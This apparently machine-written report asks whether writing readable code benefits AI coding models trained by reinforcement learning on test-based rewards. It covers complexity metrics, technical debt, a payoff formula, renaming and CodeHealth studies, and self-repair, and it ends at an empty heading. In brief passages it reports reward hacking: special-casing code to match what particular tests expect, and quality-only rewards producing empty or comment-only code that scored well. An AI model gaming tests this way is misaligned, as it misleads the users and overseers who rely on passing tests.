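# Whether readable code pays off for the AI model that writes it

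## When readable code would pay the model that writes it

Readable code is code whose purpose and structure a reader can work out with little effort. Programmers have long valued it because most of their work is changing existing programs. AI language models now write a large share of new software, and the next reader of a program is often a model too, sometimes the same one that wrote it a few minutes earlier. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding code that passes its tests. Tests check only what the code does when it runs, so clarity doesn't directly affect the reward. A model trained this way might still learn to write readable code if doing so makes its own later work easier. That would depend on how long the later work goes on, what the reward measures, and how much clear code helps the model.

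### Agents, tests and episodes

A coding agent is a language model with software tools that let it act on files as well as produce text. In a typical setup described by the AI company Together AI, the agent gets a project's files, a terminal for running commands, a search tool, a file editor and sometimes a "finish" tool to signal that the job is complete. The job may be a pull request, a proposed change to a project such as a bug fix. The agent reads some files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

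Reinforcement learning trains the agent on jobs of this kind. The model attempts a task, a grading program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Together AI's environments use a test-only reward, which is positive if the changed code passes all the tests in the project's automated test suite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and finds that rewards from compiling and running code dominate the field. It recommends such rewards wherever tests are available, because they are the most faithful measure of whether a program works. It also points out that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand. Other graders catch some of what tests miss. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*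 (2026), a model wrote a checklist for each task, and these checklists flagged unnecessary edits and neglected edge cases in changes that had passed the tests.

An episode is one complete run, from the first instruction to the last reward. Reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later in the same episode. If an episode contains only one pull request, the agent's code is tested once, and no later reward depends on the code the agent leaves behind.

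Suppose instead that the episode continues after the agent has written a small billing program and passed the tests. The agent must now add discounts, a second currency and refunds in turn, with new tests each time. If its first version was hard to follow, it may misread a variable or overlook a second copy of a rule, and then fail a later test. Clarity thus affects the agent's score, even though nobody grades it, because the agent has to read its own code. Readable code then has instrumental value, meaning that it helps achieve another goal, in this case passing later tests.

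### What makes code maintainable

Maintainability is how easily someone can correct and extend code later without breaking what already works. The programmer Martin Fowler, in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), calls this internal quality because users cannot see it, and he explains its benefits mostly by how it makes code easier to read. Before adding a feature, a programmer has to find out where it fits. If separate modules (self-contained parts of the program) handle separate concerns, he can read a few hundred lines and ignore the rest of a 500,000-line system. Clear names let him understand what a piece of code does without tracing it. Small functions help because each replaces a run of statements with one descriptive name. Duplication is harmful because a programmer who changes a rule in one place has to find every other copy. In principle, all of this applies to a model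 too, since it also has to find the relevant lines, read them and infer what they do.

Code that works can still be poor in this respect. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, asked agents to add support for the GitLab service to CCMenu, a small Mac application. Some requests to GitLab carry an access token and others need none, but the agent had written functions that required one. When the compiler reported errors, the agent inserted an empty string wherever the token was missing. The program then compiled and more or less worked, but an empty string now meant "no token", a convention that anyone writing code to call those functions would have to know and follow. The right fix was to mark the token as optional, which in the Swift language takes a single question mark in the function's declaration. Doernenburg also found agents copying the logic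 for building web addresses into several places, often without an option that testing relied on. He presents this as an anecdote. The token episode involved an older model, Sonnet 3.5, and he found the code of its successor, Sonnet 4.5, better but still not of high quality.

Researchers often measure such differences with static metrics, which are scores computed from the text of the code without running it. The most common is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the linearly independent paths through a function, which in practice is 1 plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. Cognitive complexity, a later measure from the company SonarSource, is meant to track how hard the flow of control is to follow. Under the rules in *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), each break in the top-to-bottom flow adds 1, and an `if`, loop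 or similar structure adds a further 1 for each such structure it is nested inside. An `else` adds 1 whatever its depth, and an early `return` adds nothing.

This ten-line Python function computes a shipping fee. Its comments show what each line adds to the cyclomatic score and then to the cognitive score.

```python
def shipping_fee(order):             # +1, 0
    if order.items:                  # +1, +1
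        if order.country == "GB":    # +1, +2
            if order.total >= 50:    # +1, +3
                return 0
            else:                    #  0, +1
                return 4
        else:                        #  0, +1
            return 12
    return 0
```

The cyclomatic complexity is 4 and the cognitive complexity is 8. The next version returns the same fee for every order:

```python
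def shipping_fee(order):             # +1, 0
    if not order.items:              # +1, +1
        return 0
    if order.country != "GB":        # +1, +1
        return 12
    if order.total >= 50:            # +1, +1
        return 0
    return 4
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is still 4, because it still has four paths and needs four test cases to cover them, but its cognitive complexity has dropped to 3. Campbell makes the same point in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* with a function that sums prime numbers and another that turns numbers into words. Both score 4 on cyclomatic complexity, but they score 7 and 1 on cognitive complexity. *Validation of the Cognitive Complexity Metric for Code Comprehension* gives the newer measure some independent support, finding that high values go with longer times to understand code and poorer ratings from developers.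 But both metrics measure only control flow. Renaming `shipping_fee` to `f` and `order` to `x` would make the function harder to read without changing either score. A low score is therefore weak evidence of readability, and a model could learn to lower it without making its code any clearer.

### Technical debt and the break-even point

Debt is a standard metaphor in software engineering for weighing effort now against effort later. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building financial software, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the programmers repay it soon with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole organisation to a standstill. The term "technical debt" has since widened to cover many kinds of shortcuts, as *Managing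 Technical Debt* notes.

Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a well-organised program but six to add to a confusing one. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Cleaning up the code first would take five days, so a single feature would take nine days instead of six. The clean-up would save a day over three similar features, which would take 17 days in total instead of 18. Fowler adds that interest is due only when someone has to change the code in question, so ugly code that nobody touches creates no extra work.

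Fowler generalises this as the design stamina hypothesis. The graph behind it, which *Breaking Up the Behemoth* describes, plots the total functionality a team has delivered against time. A team that neglects design delivers more at first but slows down as changes get harder, until it is overtaken by a team that started more slowly and kept its pace by attending to design. The point where the lines cross is the design payoff line, and neglecting design is faster only before it. Fowler puts the crossing at weeks, not months, but his evidence is the opinion of skilled developers he knows, and he concedes that nobody can measure a software team's output well enough to draw the curves from data. In 2024 he added a study by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg of 39 proprietary codebases, in which low-quality files had 15 times the defect density and issues in them took more than twice as long to fix.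 That is suggestive, but a hard problem could make a file both messy and slow to fix.

For a model in training, the question becomes whether an episode lasts long enough to reach the crossing.

### The payoff condition

Compare two ways of doing the current task, one quick and one readable, in an episode where *n* later tasks build on the result. Each task earns a reward of 1 if its tests pass. The reward also falls by λ for every token the agent reads or writes, a token being the short piece of text, often a word or part of one, in which models process language. The readable way takes *c* extra tokens now and lowers the chance of passing the current task by δ, perhaps because the extra restructuring introduces a mistake. On each later task it raises the chance of success by Δp and saves *s* tokens. Adding up the differences over the episode, readable code earns more expected reward when

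nΔp + λ(ns − c) − δ > 0.

The first term is the gain in later successes, the second is the net saving in tokens, weighted by the reward's token penalty, and the third is the success given up now. As an invented example, suppose the reward doesn't penalize tokens (λ = 0), and readable code raises the chance of passing each later task by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01) but lowers the chance of passing the current one by two (δ = 0.02).

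| Later tasks (n) | Gain on later tasks | Loss on current task | Net change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.06 |

The same habit costs reward in a short episode, breaks even in a slightly longer one and earns reward in a long one.

Fowler's clean-up is a special case of the formula. If readability affects only effort, so that Δp and δ are both zero, and the weight λ on each token is positive, the condition reduces to n > c/s. Fowler's clean-up takes five days and saves two days per feature, so n must exceed 2.5, and the clean-up saves time overall from the third feature. λ affects the size of the gain but not the break-even point. For example, with an invented λ of one millionth of a point per token, 50,000 extra tokens now and 20,000 saved on each later task, the total gain after three later tasks is 0.01 points.

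Most of the formula's simplifications overstate the benefit of readable code. It treats every later task as drawing equally on the earlier code, whereas Fowler's qualification implies that only tasks touching that code should count towards *n*. It also gives distant rewards the same weight as near ones, though many training methods discount them. If the first later task counts for 0.9 and each subsequent task for 0.9 of the one before it, the example above no longer breaks even at *n* = 2 and shows a gain only from *n* = 3. However, δ may be negative, because splitting a problem into well-named parts can help a model solve it the first time. Readable code can then benefit the model even if there are no later tasks.

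The answer depends mostly on Δp, and there are reasons to expect it to be either small or large for a model. An agent that still has its earlier reasoning in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, hardly needs a good name to recall what a variable holds. It can also read a whole file in seconds, or easily replace a bad function with a new one. These advantages shrink as the program outgrows the window, or when each later task begins with a fresh context and only the code survives. The agent is then much like Fowler's programmer, puzzling over names a colleague chose six months ago.

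### What the reward leaves out

When λ is zero, *s* and *c* both drop out of the condition. A reward based only on tests would not change even if the model did its later tasks with half the reading. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) found that agents used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on cleaner code, with no change in the pass rate. If that result held within a training episode where tokens were free, the saving would give the model no reason to write cleaner code.

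A binding budget changes this even at λ = 0. If an agent has limited steps or context and wastes too much of either deciphering its own code, it runs out before it finishes and the tests fail. Saving effort then makes success more likely, and that gain enters the formula through Δp. A budget that the agent rarely exhausts has no such effect. Some developers do penalize length. Masud and colleagues describe EffiReasonTrans, a system for translating code between languages, whose reward combines the test pass rate with a term based on length. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* gives some indication of what happens when effort carries little penalty. The company, which makes coding agents, reports that with more reinforcement learning its model iterated for more turns on hard problems, and that its staff saw overthinking and excessive self-checking when they used it.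 Hard problems may need the extra turns, however.

Readable code has a second kind of benefit, which comes after the training episode ends. A user who accepts an agent's pull request on Monday may ask for an extension on Thursday. Clear code will help whoever writes the extension, human or model, but by then the training episode is long over. The formula omits this gain because *n* counts only the later tasks inside the episode. A salaried programmer, by contrast, is likely to work with her own code again, and her employer is likely to notice if it slows her down. A human team may reach Fowler's payoff line within weeks, but that may still be after the end of every episode in which a model learns.

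Whether readable code helps a model and whether training would reward the habit of writing it are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first depends on Δp and *s*, which an experimenter can measure by giving a model clean and messy versions of the same program. The second depends on the whole inequality, including the episode length, token price and upfront cost in the developer's set-up. Models could work markedly better on readable code and still learn nothing about writing it from one-task episodes.

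Even a positive total may be hard to detect in training. In the eight-task case, the gain was 0.06. If each of the nine tasks in the episode passes about half the time, independently of the others, the total score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting a difference of 0.06 at twice its standard error would then take about 5,000 episodes of readable code and another 5,000 of quick code. A training run may well include that many, but the model would have to write in both styles, and the effect of style would be mixed with the effects of every other habit that changes the score. Masud and colleagues identify sparse, highly variable feedback from tests as a recurring problem in long tasks, regardless of coding style. There may also be easier ways to earn the same reward, such as special-casing, where a model writes code that produces the answers particular tests expect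 without implementing the general behaviour.

### Habit and explicit quality rewards

A model can write clean code for reasons unrelated to its later tasks, most obviously habit. Language models first learn to predict text, including a lot of code by people who named their variables sensibly and split up their functions, so they tend to write that way from the start. The habit may survive reinforcement learning if it doesn't lower the reward. Training also often includes KL regularisation, which penalises the model for drifting far from the output of a reference model, usually the one it started as. So if a model writes clean code after training that rewarded only passing tests, that doesn't prove the cleanliness helped it earn reward.

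The other reason is that a developer may reward quality directly. Cognition describes training environments for its model SWE-1.5 that combine ordinary tests with rubrics for code quality and an agent that tries out the finished product. Clear code then earns reward even in an episode with a single task, provided the grader recognises its clarity, which is difficult. REAL, the system in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), combines unit tests with automatic analysis of the code. A model trained on the quality reward alone wrote safer code that worked less often. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for quality even produced empty code or only comments, which scored well. It also notes that REAL measures maintainability with a type checker, a program that verifies whether values are of the expected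 kind. Type checking covers only a small part of what makes code readable. One safeguard is to reward secondary qualities only once the code works. Masud and colleagues describe a method, Posterior-GRPO, that does this for the quality of a model's reasoning.

The three explanations predict different results. If readable code benefits the model in later tasks, a model trained on long chains of dependent tasks should come to write more of it than the same model trained on single tasks with the same tests. If the model writes clean code out of habit, it should do so in both cases, with no growing difference between them. If training explicitly rewards quality, the code should improve in whatever the grader measures, with or without later tasks, and possibly in nothing else.

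## Whether models work better on readable code: names and code-health scores

Readable code can earn a model more reward on later tasks only if the model works better on it, which is not obvious. A model may need good names less than a person does, since it can repeat a name like `x7` as exactly as `customer_total`. But it learned to program from text in which names usually described what they referred to, so it may depend on good names as much as people do.

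Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some change the names in a program without changing its behaviour and see whether models do worse. Others score existing programs for quality and check whether models do better on those with high scores.

### Taking the names away

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed everything in two sets of programs and tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on them. One set, ClassEval, contains Python classes (bundles of related data and functions) with variable names that are typically about eight characters long. The other, LiveCodeBench, contains solutions to programming contest problems, where most names are one or two letters.

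In the first task, the models summarised the code and GPT-4o graded the summaries on a scale that the researchers converted to percentages. For whole classes, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3% to 58.7% after renaming, Llama's from 86.2% to 66.4%, Qwen's from 87.2% to 72.1% and DeepSeek's from 87.7% to 76.7%. When GPT-4o summarised a class that implemented Minesweeper, it recognised the game and described how a player wins, but after the names were removed it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. On the contest solutions, three models lost only 3 to 6 points and Llama gained slightly. Those programs had few informative names in the first place, and a standard algorithm is often recognisable from its structure.

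Some of the drop in ClassEval scores was unavoidable, because a good summary includes information that appears only in the names. If a class stores patients' records and renaming removes the word "patient", no reader could tell whose records they are. The drop therefore reflects both information that renaming destroyed and information that a better reader could have recovered.

The second task, execution prediction, avoids this problem. The model receives a program and a test that calls it, and must predict the exact output. It doesn't need the names for this, since renaming variables doesn't change how a program runs. The researchers kept only complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and tried four renaming schemes. The table shows each scheme applied to the header of the shipping function from the previous section, using invented names, along with the share of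 correct predictions averaged over the four models.

| Scheme | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | `shipping_fee(order)` | 85% | 90% |
| Numbered placeholders | `method1(var1)` | 81% | 83% |
| Look-alike strings | `lllIIlIl(llIIllIl)` | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from another field | `glucagon_d6(adrenaline_fd)` | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading names | `count_refunds(customer)` | 81% | 87% |

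Every scheme lowered the average on both sets. On ClassEval a single program is worth 2.7 points, so the smaller differences between schemes mean little.

Le and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization. Both benchmarks are public, so the programs and their outputs may have been in the models' training data, and familiar names may help a model recall an output instead of working it out. To check, the researchers gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then counted how often a model still gave the old one. With the original names on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs and Llama for 9. With look-alike names, each did so for 5. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so for 2 and Llama for 3.

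Memory doesn't seem to explain everything, however. DeepSeek never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench, yet its score there fell from 99.3% to 91.8% with look-alike names. A likelier cause is that the model mixes up names such as `lllIIlIl` and `llIIllIl` when it traces the program. That would also explain why look-alikes lowered scores the most on both sets, while placeholders, which are just as uninformative but easy to tell apart, lowered them less.

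Any benefit that good names bring through recall would disappear when a model works on its own code, because it has no memorised outputs for a billing program it wrote ten minutes ago. Good names would still help it tell variables apart, but even dull names such as `var1` and `var2` provide much of that benefit.

### Wrong names that survive a rewrite

A misleading name can also remain after the code is rewritten. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 JavaScript programs with plausible but wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. When the code was otherwise readable, the model inferred the direction of the force from the arithmetic and corrected the name.

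The result changed after an obfuscator had processed the programs. An obfuscator scrambles code to make it hard to read, and this one moves a program's names into an encoded list. Asked to restore the code, the model decoded the list and put the wrong names back in all 13 baseline runs. It often still described the operation correctly, as when it wrote a comment about repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`. Three prompts that told it to check the names made no difference in nine runs. When asked for a fresh implementation instead, the model used the wrong names in only 20% of runs on one program and in none on the other.

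This evidence is thin. It comes from two programs and one author, who designed the tests and scored some of the results knowing which names were wrong. It suggests that the model could tell what the code did and still keep a bad name, because the task seemed to call for preserving what was there. An agent extending its own program also has reason to preserve what is there, but its code is not scrambled. In readable code, Opus 4.6 did correct the names, although Guzmán Lorenzo tried this only in single exploratory runs.

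### People and models on the same programs

If models and people read code in similar ways, they should find the same programs hard. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, using tasks from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer-science undergraduates predicted the outputs of 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines. Each function came in five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with flattened control flow, and one with both flattening and uninformative names. Flattening cuts a function into pieces and adds code that decides which piece runs next, so a reader can no longer follow the steps from top to bottom. Seven small models with at most 8 billion parameters each attempted the same tasks.

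| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Uninformative names | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Flattened | 34% | 57% | 38% |
| Flattened, uninformative names | 31% | 56% | 33% |

The table shows the students and the two strongest models. Uninformative names hardly affected any of them. Misleading names lowered both models' scores by 11 to 12 points but the students' by only 2, and flattening lowered all three scores. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, 56% against 40%, which no model matched. That result comes from a small subgroup, but it fits the idea that experts stop trusting names and follow the logic.

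The researchers also checked whether each model's accuracy rose and fell with the students' across tasks. For four models trained to reason step by step before answering, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 means an identical ranking of tasks by difficulty. For the other three, they were between 0.02 and 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Those three rarely got more than a fifth of the answers right, which leaves little variation to correlate. But low accuracy can't fully explain the weak correlations, since the highest correlation belonged to Phi-4 Mini, a reasoning model that was right only 3 to 6% of the time.

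So the things that make code harder for people and for reasoning models overlap somewhat, but far from completely. Obfuscation also lengthened the models' reasoning. In a separate set of 50 problems, correct answers took an average of 911 tokens of reasoning on the original code and 976 on the flattened code, about 7% more. These are extreme changes to tiny functions, and the models are much weaker than those that now do most agentic coding.

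### CodeHealth and refactoring

Most messy code has long functions, deep nesting and too many responsibilities in one place, rather than being scrambled. Researchers have studied how this kind of code affects models mainly with a metric called CodeHealth. The Swedish company CodeScene scores each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its code smells, which are patterns that often indicate poor design, such as complex functions, deeply nested conditions and duplicated logic. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or more and puts files below 4 in its worst category. It designed the metric to reflect how hard code is for people to understand.

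Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked models to refactor 5,000 Python contest solutions, that is, to improve their design without changing what they do. Each solution was 60 to 120 lines long, and the researchers removed all comments. About half the files were healthy. After each refactoring, the researchers ran the program's tests and counted the refactoring as broken if any test failed. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two break rates.

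| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% | 7 to 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 12 to 18 |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% | 7 to 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 8 to 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% | 6 to 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | −2 to 7 |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | −1 to 4 |

The five smaller models broke healthy code clearly less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running the same model, showed no statistically significant difference. The researchers tested these two on only 1,000 files because of the cost, so the test was less sensitive, and Sonnet's interval still includes an effect of up to 7 points. Claude Code also made less risky changes. It often only renamed variables, rearranged code or adjusted spacing, and it left the CodeHealth score unchanged in most of the files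 it didn't break.

Stronger models fail less often, so they have less room for a large Δp, the added chance of passing a later task. Still, Sonnet's estimated difference of 2.7 points, if real, is larger than the one-point gain in the earlier invented example.

The sample includes only programs within a narrow range of lengths, which limits the influence of file length. In a further analysis that held constant both length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, a rise of one standard deviation in CodeHealth (about 0.65 points) increased the odds of an unbroken refactoring by roughly 20 to 40%. But the score was a poor guide to individual files. Simple decision trees using all three measures scored only 0.54 to 0.57 at separating broken from unbroken refactorings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

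The study also compared different programs rather than clean and messy versions of the same one. A difficult contest problem may lead programmers to write tangled code and may also make that code harder for a model to refactor safely. If so, tidying the code first would not remove all of the difference. Two of the paper's four authors work for CodeScene, which sells the metric.

### Writing tests for healthy and unhealthy code

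Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, changed the task to writing tests and widened the corpus to 24,620 contest solutions in Python, Java and C++. A single model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote tests for each file in one attempt. The researchers scored the tests with mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the program and the score is the share of those faults that the tests catch.

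Tests for healthier code caught more faults, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between CodeHealth and mutation score was 0.18 for Python, 0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++. Adjusting for lines of code barely changed the correlation for Java and C++ (0.20 and 0.35). For Python it dropped to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant, though only 251 Python files produced a usable score. CodeHealth was even more weakly correlated with how much of the program the tests ran (0.01 to 0.15). Some differences between CodeHealth groups were still large. In Java, the typical mutation score rose from about 35% in the lowest group to 95% in the highest.

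These scores cover only files where the model's tests ran and passed on the original program. If the model's tests failed more often on messy code, the comparison would leave out many of the worst cases.

Unhealthy files also took more tokens to read. The typical prompt was about 45% longer for the lowest-scoring Java files than for the highest-scoring ones, and 44% longer in C++. In both languages, unhealthy files still had more tokens than healthy files with the same number of lines. In C++, adjusting for the number of characters nearly removed this link for two of the four tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so for those two the extra tokens came mostly from longer lines. In Python, there was no clear link among files with the same number of lines. As with the refactoring study, two of the four authors work for CodeScene.

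### Review costs and the size of the file

Neither study shows what happens when an agent explores a real project over many steps. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, examined 465 pull requests that AI agents had written for 246 public repositories. Four agents reviewed each one for aspects such as security and design, and a fifth tried to fix the problems they found. The researchers repeated this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 5. They pre-registered the study, publicly committing to a hypothesis and an analysis method before they looked at the results.

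After adjusting for the number of lines changed, the programming language and the repository, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1% fewer tokens for DeepSeek, 4.8% fewer for Qwen and 3.5% fewer for Sonnet. The models used an estimated 22 to 35% fewer tokens, or about 91,000 to 360,000 fewer, on a typical healthy pull request (scoring 9.7) than on a typical unhealthy one (scoring 2.8). Most of the difference came from reviewing rather than fixing. On unhealthy code, the reviewers took more turns and read more text but wrote about the same number of comments. Qwen's result is less secure than DeepSeek's because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis excludes pull requests in which a reviewer got stuck and the system had to stop it.

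The typical file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. When the researchers also adjusted for the total length of the files the metric had scored, the saving per point shrank from 6.1% to about 1% for DeepSeek and from 4.8% to about 2% for Qwen, while Sonnet used about 2% more tokens on healthier code. None of the three adjusted effects was distinguishable from zero.

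Gullstrand Heander and colleagues think poor design raises the cost by making files larger, so they don't see file size as a separate cause. A file that takes on too many jobs grows long, and the agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so they needed more steps to find the relevant parts. CodeHealth also counts some signs of excessive size as smells. But a file can be long for other reasons, such as holding generated code or many simple test cases. The effects of design and file size can't be separated in this sample because CodeHealth and file size were too closely related, with correlations of about −0.7.

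The explanation affects which habits would help a model that writes code. If long files are the problem, splitting them into coherent modules would save tokens later, but simplifying a function without shortening its file might save very little. A different tool for searching files could also reduce the penalty without changing the code.

The study measured token use but not whether the comments were right or the fixes worked, so it is evidence about *s*, the tokens saved per later task, and not about Δp. Trivedi's experiment, which ran full agents on cleaner and messier code, also found that cleaner code saved tokens.

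One of the four authors works for CodeScene, which provided access to the tool. The paper acknowledges that every validation of CodeHealth it cites had authors from the company. For outside evidence, it cites Ramirez and Ekler (2025), who used a different measure, the Maintainability Index, to predict whether agents would resolve software issues. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.10 with one set of agent software and 0.44 with another. How much a model gains from clean code may therefore depend heavily on the agent software around it.

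### Which features help models

The renaming experiments and the CodeHealth studies test almost entirely different properties of code. The renaming experiments change names but not structure, and Claude Code's cautious refactorings showed that changing every name in a file usually leaves its CodeHealth score the same. Evidence that models work better on files with high CodeHealth scores therefore doesn't show that they need good names.

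Comments have had less attention. Borg and colleagues stripped them out before testing, so their results cover only code without comments. Guzmán Lorenzo planted false comments and found that they had no effect on Opus 4.6's analysis. But *When Names Disappear* cites a benchmark by Lam and colleagues (2025), who included misleading comments among their changes to the code and found that models relied too heavily on natural-language cues. Both tests used incorrect comments, so neither shows whether an accurate comment helps a model that can already read the code.

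None of these experiments varies formatting alone. Consistent spacing and line breaks clearly help people scan a page. A model might do as well without them, but testing that would require comparing its performance on identical programs laid out differently.

The review study offers a little evidence about individual smells. Complex functions and complex conditions were associated with higher fixing costs for all three models. Duplicated code was not, although the researchers had predicted it would be. For a better test, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest changing one smell at a time in otherwise matching code. That would show which smells make work harder for a model and which merely tend to appear in files that are hard for other reasons.

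The refactoring results also suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve, but it is unclear by how much. In the review study, the effect was smallest for Sonnet 5 of the three models, but it was largest for Sonnet 5 in an earlier pilot, so the order is not reliable. The researchers also left out the most powerful models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Apart from the review study, these experiments mostly gave a model one attempt at one task on one short program. That setting leaves out much of what good structure is for. A model reading a 100-line contest solution doesn't have to find which of forty files contains a rule, or remember to change a second copy of the rule elsewhere.

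## Models repairing their own short programs

In self-repair, a model revises its own failing code after seeing error messages and test results. This is closer to this report's question than refactoring other people's contest solutions, because the model has to read code it wrote itself. If readable code helps the model that wrote it, the benefit could appear as early as the first repair.

### One round of repair

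Suppose the task is to find the longest run of consecutive days on which someone practised the piano. The model writes this function:

```python
def longest_streak(days):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for practised in days:
        if practised:
            current += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, current)
            current = 0
    return best
```

A test runs the function on the list `True, False, True, True`. It should return 2 but returns 1. The model then receives the task, its program and the test result, and explains that `best` changes only when a missed day ends a streak, so a streak still running on the last day never counts. The model changes the last line to `return max(best, current)`, and the tests run again.

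Explaining the failure is the hard part. A careless reader who sees "expected 2, got 1" might conclude that the count starts too low and set `current` to 1 at the top. The failing test would then pass, but the function would return 2 instead of 1 for the list `True, False`. If no visible test covers such a list, the repair loop ends with a program that is still wrong.

Chen, Lin, Schärli and Zhou made this loop well known in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023). They had models study the results of running their code and explain the code line by line, as programmers sometimes do aloud to find their own mistakes. In the example, a model doing this would reach the `else` branch, notice that only this branch updates `best`, and find no update after the loop. Adnan and Kuhn report in *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) that the method allowed up to ten rounds, but successful repairs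 usually took no more than three.

### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

If a model's program fails a test, the model can repair it or write a new one from the task description. A second try of any kind raises the chance of success, so a fair test of repair has to compare it with starting over. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. They compared the pass rate with repair to the pass rate from independent drafts alone, with the same total number of programs in each case, counting both drafts and repairs.

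Overall, repairing failed drafts raised pass rates slightly or not at all compared with writing new ones. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts for an APPS problem and repaired each failure once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh drafts. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair across APPS as a whole, but on the hardest problems its pass rate rose by up to 34% relative to fresh drafts. Within a given budget, all three models did better with extra drafts than with extra repairs of the same draft. Olausson and colleagues suggest this is because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

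Counting only programs makes repair look slightly better than it is, because the model also has to write the explanation. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison counting all the tokens the models wrote, and found the same overall trends. The table uses invented figures to show how the tokens might add up for a short program, including those the model reads.

| Step | Repair (tokens) | Fresh attempt (tokens) |
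|---|---|---|
| Read the task | 300 | 300 |
| Read the failing program | 200 | 0 |
| Read the test output | 50 | 0 |
| Write an explanation | 250 | 0 |
| Write a program | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

One repair takes as much compute as two fresh attempts. If each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of two will pass 36% of the time, so repair is better only if it works more often than that. On a harder task, where a fresh attempt has a 5% chance, repair has to work more than just under 10% of the time. But repair usually succeeds less often on harder tasks too. Olausson and colleagues found that the two success rates rise and fall together, which makes it difficult to predict which option will work better on a given kind of problem.

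### Diagnosis as the bottleneck

To find out what limited repair, the researchers had one model explain why a program failed and another fix it. At every budget tested, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better with a stronger model's explanations than when they used their own or wrote new drafts.

Sixteen participants then explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, two people to each program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote 25 repairs from each of two of its own explanations per program. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

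| Problem level | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both columns, so the explanations must account for the difference. GPT-4's own explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. Most of the participants' explanations were prose with an occasional one-line expression, and only two of the 80 included pseudocode or Python, so the participants were not simply giving GPT-4 the answer.

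This partly supports the idea that clear code would help. A good explanation depends on reading the program accurately, which clear code makes easier. It may also depend on having a better idea, which clearer variable names would not supply. People were somewhat more likely than GPT-4 to propose a large change, such as treating the problem as a different kind of graph problem.

Later systems have tried to improve the diagnosis. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes FLARE, in which a small separate model marks suspicious lines before the main model revises the program. Its designers reasoned that a failed test gives too little information about where the fault is, and that a model's criticism of its own code is too general.

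### How repair gains fade

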